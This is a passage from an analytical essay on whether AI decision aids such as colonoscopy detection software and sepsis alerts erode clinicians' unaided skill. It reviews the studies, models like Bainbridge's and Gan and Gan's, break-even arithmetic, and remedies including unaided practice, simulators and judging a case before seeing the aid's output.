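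Budzyń and colleagues reply that the second group included more men and more patients under sedation, both of which would normally raise detection. But that group was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and age affects detection much more. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment for age used only those two age groups, so it could not correct for age differences within them. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second. These gaps support Zhou's view that some confounding probably remains.

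The results with AI do not show whether the doctors lost skill or their new patients had fewer adenomas. An earlier randomised trial found that the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If only the patients had changed, the software might have raised detection from 22.4% to about 27%, which is close to the actual rate of 25.3%. But that rate is just as consistent with a loss of skill that the software partly offset.

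Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers defend their finding by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons, but this makes a true loss of skill surprising too. A change in habits is easier to believe. One sign of it would be doctors spending less time inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, but the researchers had no data on this.

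The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's drop could be due to chance. Much of the overall result therefore depends on five people, and it could reflect a change in their patients. Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons. They also say that the larger falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average.

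In their reply to the letters, three of the researchers describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They accept Levartovsky and Kopylov's point that they left out sessile serrated lesions, flatter growths that are harder to see, and think the effect might be larger for these. Romańczyk also said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*.

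### Later results from Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no such decline. The table sets them beside the Polish one.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | Doctors at one centre, excluding novices |
| When they worked without AI | On alternate days, while still using AI on others | After AI was removed | In rooms without AI, while still using it in others |
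| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one growth of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Unaided detection before and after exposure | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% | No decline over three years |

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% but had no measurable effect on the experienced doctors' rate. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

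For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as large as the one estimated in Poland (an odds ratio of 0.69), but it allows a drop from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure could also have missed part of an effect like the Polish one. It left out growths under 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas did not fall, so the doctors there may have been missing mainly small ones.

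Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Mori was an author of both studies, so the explanation comes partly from someone who helped report the decline.

The Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a centre that had the software in half of its rooms from 2021 to 2023. Much like the Polish doctors, the doctors there worked both with and without AI throughout, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same.

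Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI, so neither shows how the doctors would have changed without it. This matters most for the less experienced Norwegians, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first on average. They might have improved in that time by doing more colonoscopies, so an unchanged result could mean that they had failed to learn. It is unclear how much improvement to expect, because another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 examinations. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

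Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas in the rooms without AI, and suggest that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI, compared with 16 and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. The difference in high-grade adenomas is very small per patient, but the difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The team attributes it to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and doctors would not need software to see them. That is plausible, but a doctor can still maintain her detection rate by finding more small growths while getting worse at spotting dangerous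 ones.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have long relied on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

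The Polish team's reply to its critics cites another study of pilots, by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), as evidence that excessive automation has diminished manual skills. Casner's results suggest that pilots' thinking suffers more than their handling of the aircraft. That would make a right to override less useful, since operators have to notice that a system is wrong before they can use any skill in acting without it. But Casner's study measured the pilots' performance only at the time of the test, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost.

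These findings are about automation that flies most of a journey, so they give little reason to oppose the duty to obey collision warnings. A collision warning takes over one decision for a few seconds, and a pilot who obeys every warning gets almost as much practice at flying as one who doesn't. But a nurse whose hospital attaches a protocol to every sepsis alert may give up a judgement that she used to make several times a day.

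### People who learn with an aid

The best evidence on how skills form comes from software engineering. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which 52 engineers completed a coding task with a software library that was new to them. According to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*, half had an AI assistant and the rest used only documentation and other online resources. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

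The experiment assigned the assistant at random, which avoids the main weakness of the Polish study. It shows that people can complete a task with AI while learning less from it. But the quiz came soon after a single task, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last or would close with more experience.

How the engineers used the assistant also seemed to matter. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports that those who mostly left the solution to the AI, or kept revising its output without first understanding the problem, had the most difficulty. Those who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations did better. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have scored higher however they used it. If the way people use the assistant does cause the difference, requiring operators to follow an aid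 is worrying, because they would be doing roughly what the weakest learners did.

Other research suggests that people can learn from an aid and keep what they learned. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and did not assign them randomly, so the AI group may simply have been more able. The gains of Okumura's high detectors could be another example. The Japanese team suggests that these doctors carried over skills from working with the software, but they also had three more years of practice.

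In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined millions of moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves rose markedly after programs began to beat the best humans, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Players study with these programs but must play matches without them, so they get plenty of unaided practice and can check each decision against a stronger program's afterwards. A nurse who receives an alert while treating a patient gets neither the unaided practice nor the chance to compare decisions afterwards.

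### Separating lost skill from changed reliance

Most studies of decision aids are not designed to detect how reliance affects operators' skill. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 papers on randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They propose measuring four effects separately.

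Let Y(past, now) be the average result at a given time, where each entry is 1 if operators have the aid and 0 if they do not. The effects are:

- immediate effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- habituation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)
- global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- skilling effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The immediate effect is the change in operators' results when they first get the aid. The habituation effect is the further change once they are used to it, and it captures changes in how they rely on the aid. The global effect is the sum of the two. The skilling effect is how much better or worse operators who have just lost the aid perform than operators who never had it. A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that operators learned from the aid.

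The table gives invented results for four groups of dispatchers in the same month.

| Aid in earlier months | Aid this month | Cardiac arrests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78% |
| No | Yes | 84% |
| Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Yes | No | 74% |

Here the immediate effect is +6 percentage points, the habituation effect −2, the global effect +4 and the skilling effect −4. A trial that compared only dispatchers who always had the aid with dispatchers who never did would show a gain of four points. It would not show that dispatchers who are used to the aid do worse than the others when it breaks down.

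All four groups work in the same month, so a change in callers or workload should affect them equally. The Polish researchers lacked this safeguard because they had to compare doctors who had been using AI with the same doctors several months earlier.

Wang and Baiocchi would get all four groups by assigning operators at random to schedules. Some operators have the aid throughout, some never have it, and the rest either start or stop using it at different times. A trial with five periods has ten schedules, so it needs at least ten operators and preferably many more. A simpler trial is more efficient if the only aim is to measure the global effect.

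Researchers often switch the aid on and off at random for each decision instead, as the Copenhagen trial did for each flagged call. An operator's experience with the aided cases then affects how she handles the unaided ones. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this generally biases the estimate of the global effect if results steadily improve or worsen with exposure. If the Copenhagen dispatchers had come to depend on the alerts, the trial would have overstated the alerts' benefit, which is the opposite of the bias from the learning effect mentioned earlier.

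Even a well-measured skilling effect would not show whether operators had lost an ability or stopped making an effort. To find out, researchers could also test them on recorded cases, where they know no aid is coming and have every reason to concentrate. An operator who does well on the test but badly at work probably has a problem with attention. The effect also describes only the moment when the aid disappears, so researchers would have to keep following those operators to learn whether they recover, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect.

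None of the studies described here varied whether people had to follow the aid. The Polish software came on automatically, but the doctors could ignore its markings. In Norway, the doctors had to switch the software on themselves. The two studies also differed in their patients, their measure and when they tested unaided work, so letting doctors choose when to use the software may not explain why the Norwegian result was better.

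A hospital could answer the question by adding a final stage to the trial proposed earlier, in which randomly chosen wards must follow the alerts and the others may override them. For a few weeks, it would hide the alerts from the nurses on all the wards, while someone else monitored the alerts to keep patients safe, and compare how many cases of sepsis the nurses in each group recognised.

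## Whether skill can be kept, and when its loss is acceptable

Engineers worried about lost skill long before anyone looked for it in colonoscopy. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which discusses industrial plants and cockpits where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator, who had to monitor the controller and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation made both tasks harder.

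Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors the system may become an inexperienced one. Yet she takes over only when something has gone wrong, and then she needs more skill than usual. Her ability to diagnose faults also suffers, because people quickly recall only the knowledge they use often.

Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated operator cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making her keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the automatic controller because it makes better decisions than she does, she has no good standard for checking those decisions.

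Bainbridge suspected that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors would never have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. But she allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. A nurse who receives several doubtful sepsis alerts in a shift gets similar practice, as long as she has to judge them.

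### Losing the means to check a mandate

To notice that an alert is wrong, a nurse has to form her own picture of the patient and see that the two don't match. A duty to follow every alert takes that practice away. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who follow a computer's advice, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. If nurses lose the ability to notice wrong alerts because they have to obey them, a mandate that was justified when it began may become hard to check later.

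Suppose a hospital finds that its system is right in 90% of cases and its nurses in 80%, so it requires the nurses to follow the system. Some years later, the system's accuracy has fallen to 80% because the patients have changed, and the nurses' has fallen to 70% because they have stopped judging cases. A new comparison would still put the system 10 points ahead, so the hospital would keep the requirement, even though the system is now only as accurate as the nurses used to be.

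Losing operators' skill is less dangerous where an employer can find the aid's errors without their help. Copenhagen's emergency service could compare its alerts with a national registry of cardiac arrests. Sepsis records are a less independent check, because they depend partly on whether clinicians suspected sepsis, and requiring clinicians to follow alerts may have weakened that judgement.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how an organisation could lose this ability without being careless. They measure how well reviewers tell errors from acceptable work by an index, d′, whose square is a sum:

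d′² = b + K + G

Here b is what people can detect without special training, K is what their skill adds, and G is what an automated checker adds. In most conditions, each unit of skill catches fewer extra errors as G grows, as long as the checker is working, so an organisation that pays to maintain skill will maintain less of it.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one (G rises from 2.25 to 16) leads the organisation to let K fall from 5.12 to 0.48. While the checker is running, error detection rises from 86.8% to 99.3%. When the checker first fails, staff alone detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weak checker. These figures follow from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured whether hospitals behave this way. The simulated organisation also knows at once that the checker has failed and starts retraining,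 whereas a nurse who receives a wrong alert is not told that it is wrong.

### The case for letting a skill go

The organisation with the strong checker still does better overall. Over the long run, including periods when the checker fails, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. If all errors are equally bad, the organisation with the strong checker was right to accept the loss of skill.

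History gives some support to the view that losing a skill can be acceptable. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, recalls that sailors gave up reading the stars for sextants, and later sextants for satellite navigation. Early motorists had to be part-time mechanics. People lost these skills while overall performance improved, and Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise reports that the field evidence that AI weakens unaided work is thin and contested, and contrasts it with a large contrary record from earlier technologies.

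Keeping a skill also has a downside. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of a firm, treats it as an investment. The firm loses output now by keeping a worker engaged in a task that AI does better, but gains a more capable worker for when the AI fails. In a hospital, the lost output may be a missed diagnosis.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026) accepts that calculators did not ruin numeracy, but attributes this to pupils learning arithmetic first and the calculator doing only a limited part of the work. A mandate meets both conditions if it covers one kind of alert and applies to experienced nurses, but neither if it covers most of a nurse's decisions from her first day.

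Appiah also wants to keep reserve skills, which people rarely need but must have in an emergency. He argues that often only a few people need to have them, and gives the example of the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic celestial navigation because an enemy might jam satellite signals. Relying on a few people works when everyone can see the failure. A ship's crew know when they have lost the signal and can turn to an officer who can navigate by the stars, but a nurse who can't tell that an alert is wrong has no reason to call a colleague who could.

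Employers should therefore ask which skill an exception depends on. If monitors detect early sepsis better than nurses do, a hospital might accept that nurses get worse at detecting it, but it could not accept that they forget why a large volume of fluid is dangerous for a dialysis patient, which is the knowledge Adam Hart used. The two skills may be hard to separate, though, because a nurse who examines fewer patients will also have fewer chances to notice a dialysis catheter.

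### A break-even sum

Simple arithmetic shows when an aid makes up for the skill it costs. Let c be the share of cases the aid covers, L the fall in unaided detection in percentage points, and g the gain in detection where the aid runs, measured from the level before adoption. The overall change is

cg − (1 − c)L

so detection is no worse overall if g is at least L(1 − c)/c.

If L is 6 points, the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, and c is 75%, roughly the share of calls that the Copenhagen model processed, then detection falls by 6 points in the quarter of cases without the aid. This lowers the overall rate by 1.5 points, so the aid must add more than 2 points in the cases where it runs to make overall detection better than before. The table varies the coverage and uses both the central estimate and the ends of the Polish study's confidence interval.

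| Share of cases covered | Gain needed if unaided detection falls by 1.6 points | By 6 points | By 10.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

With nearly complete coverage, almost any gain is enough to offset the loss. But if researchers measure the gain against unaided work after adoption, that baseline already includes the loss, so at 75% coverage the gap must exceed 8 points (L/c) rather than 2. In Poland it was about 3. Doctors there found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 24.0% afterward, counting patients examined with and without it. If reliance caused the whole fall, no level of coverage would have made up for it, because even the aided rate was below the old one.

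Appiah reaches the opposite conclusion about colonoscopy. He cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection by about 20%, and thinks this plainly outweighs the doctors' loss of sharpness. A 20% rise from 28.4% is 5.7 points. If AI were used in 75% of colonoscopies, overall detection would be about 2.8 points higher, after subtracting the effect of the doctors' decline on the rest. He is right if the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had kept their pre-AI skill. If they had already declined, as Yuichi Mori suggested in The ASCO Post, the rise might only make up for that decline.

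The gain may also be smaller in ordinary practice. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori and colleagues, 2025), a position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in which the software did not improve detection. If that is true in ordinary practice, there would be no gain in detection to offset any loss of skill.

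The calculation assumes a fixed loss, but the loss could grow as trainees replace experienced staff. Suppose the unaided detection rate of people who trained with the aid is 15 points lower than that of experienced staff once was. When these trainees make up half the workforce, the average loss is 10.5 points and the required gain rises from 2 points to 3.5.

The calculation also ignores faults that nobody notices. Suppose the aid silently fails in 5% of the cases it seems to cover, and the detection rate of operators relying on it falls by 30 percentage points in those cases. The aid must then add about 3.7 points where it works to break even. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and treats every missed case as equally serious, although the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

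A duty to comply could increase both the benefit of a decision aid and the loss of skill, because operators would act on more of the correct alerts and would probably practise less.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

The easiest remedy is to have operators commit to a view before they see the system's. A post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog argues for this, citing the risk of a generation of clinicians "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch".

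Experiments partly support this. In a study with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Their later skill was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. But participants chose how much to reason, so the relationship may reflect that more able or more interested people did more of the reasoning.

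In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners received feedback designed to make them hand less of the work to an AI assistant. When tested without the assistant, they scored close to people who had never had one. The feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill without producing any gain. Both experiments tested learning over a short period, so they don't show whether a nurse's judgement would last for years.

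Whether doctors see an AI's opinion before or after making their own diagnosis may not matter much for immediate accuracy. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Adam Rodman's team had some doctors read an AI's opinion before analysing a case, while others gave the AI their own diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed more accurately. If the two orders improve accuracy about equally, a hospital loses little accuracy by having doctors make their own diagnosis first.

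This remedy is compatible with a duty to comply. The nurse records whether she thinks the patient has sepsis before the alert appears, then acts on the alert whatever she wrote. The hospital also gets a record of disagreements that a mandate would otherwise hide. However, a nurse who knows her answer won't affect treatment may fill it in as thoughtlessly as Bainbridge's log keepers, so the hospital should tell her later which of her answers were right. A dispatcher has no time to record a judgment first, since holding back a cardiac arrest alert would delay CPR.

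### Scheduled work without the aid

Employers could also switch the aid off at set times. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand on some ordinary flights. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precise manual approach than total experience was. That fits with practice preserving skill, although the researchers did not assign the practice.

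The colonoscopy results are less encouraging. Doctors who kept doing some unaided work maintained their detection rate in Japan but not in Poland. Regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill if people treat it as a lapse in service rather than as practice.

Clinicians who practise on real patients without the aid also miss some cases they would have detected with it. Suppose an aid covers 75% of cases and raises detection in them by 3 points, while detection in the other cases has fallen by 6. Overall detection is then 0.75 points better. If the clinic switches the aid off for a tenth of the sessions it covers, this gain shrinks unless the practice reduces the 6-point loss to under 3.9. Clinicians would have to recover about a third of their lost skill, and nobody knows whether practising in one session in ten would achieve that.

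Unaided sessions conflict with a duty to comply, because the operator has no output to follow. They also conflict with the main argument for that duty, which is that patients have a claim to the fewest errors. A hospital could reduce the conflict by having a colleague monitor the hidden alerts, as in the trial proposed earlier, but it would have to pay that colleague, and patients might still face delays.

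### Simulators and minimum practice

Operators can practise on simulated cases without putting patients at risk or being exempted from the duty to follow the algorithm. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An emergency call centre can use its existing recordings, replaying calls and asking dispatchers to identify the cardiac arrests.

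Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach how a process basically behaves, but that fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so exercises should teach general ways of working out what is wrong. Nurses who use a sepsis alert, for example, might practise on simulated patients with several illnesses and have to find out which facts the system lacked.

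Exercises are also the right place for planted errors. Bainbridge warned that if a live system were made to fail occasionally to keep operators alert, they would stop trusting it. A mandate would make this practice worse, because operators would have to act on outputs that their employer knew were false.

Some regulators set minimum amounts of practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. If they fall short, they must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every licensed operator also takes an annual operating test.

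These rules are enforceable, but counting hours does not show whether anyone has kept the skill that matters. In 2016, three years after the FAA encouraged pilots to fly by hand, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency lacked a good way to know how often they did. Gan and Gan suggest basing the minimum on how many errors staff must be able to detect without the aid, and testing whether they can detect that many.

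They also warn against relying on a promise to retrain staff when the need arises. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and retraining doesn't help until four months after a failure begins, a hospital must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs (1/0.9³) to have enough throughout. Until the retraining takes effect, the hospital can tell staff to act on weaker signs. In the simulation, accepting false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5% raised initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%.

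### Delaying the aid for trainees

Trainees could learn the basics before they start using the aid. In the European society's vote, 93% agreed that clinicians need basic competence in endoscopy before they use AI. But the evidence is too limited for Mori and colleagues to recommend when trainees should start using it.

The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined the study by Pedersen and colleagues. Their unaided detection did not fall after a period with AI, as supporters of staged access would expect. But the study included nobody who had used AI from the start, so it can't show that the first 100 examinations prevented a decline.

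Keeping trainees away from every kind of AI would go too far. Appiah describes a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The tutor gave hints rather than simply supplying answers. An alert that requires a nurse to draw blood doesn't teach this way, but a hospital could use the same system to generate practice cases and explain them afterwards.

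Staged access can coexist with a mandate if someone other than the trainee is at first responsible for following the aid. A trainee could assess the patient without seeing the alert while her supervisor receives it and must act on it. Like unaided sessions, this requires two people for work that one could do.

### Measuring what staff can do alone

None of these remedies has been tested well enough for an employer to assume it works. The European statement recommends tracking measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after adoption. It also raises the possibility of pausing AI use to see what doctors can still do without it, and of withdrawing the software if it has done harm.

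A clinic can do this more easily than it can monitor one doctor. It would need about 820 unaided examinations before adoption and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Testing with cases whose answers are known requires fewer, but Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 cases with errors and 100 without are too few to detect the loss in a single period of their simulation.

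When staff must follow the system, they no longer work unaided, so testing them on recorded cases may be the only way to measure their unaided skill. The hospital should also score the system alone on the same cases. If both scores fall, the hospital will know not to be reassured that the system's lead over staff is unchanged.

The hospital could also decide in advance how far unaided detection may fall before it suspends the duty to follow the aid. If the aid covers 75% of cases and raises detection in them by 3 points, the break-even limit is a fall of 9 points. Suspending the duty would not restore the skill at once, so the hospital would need to act well before that limit.
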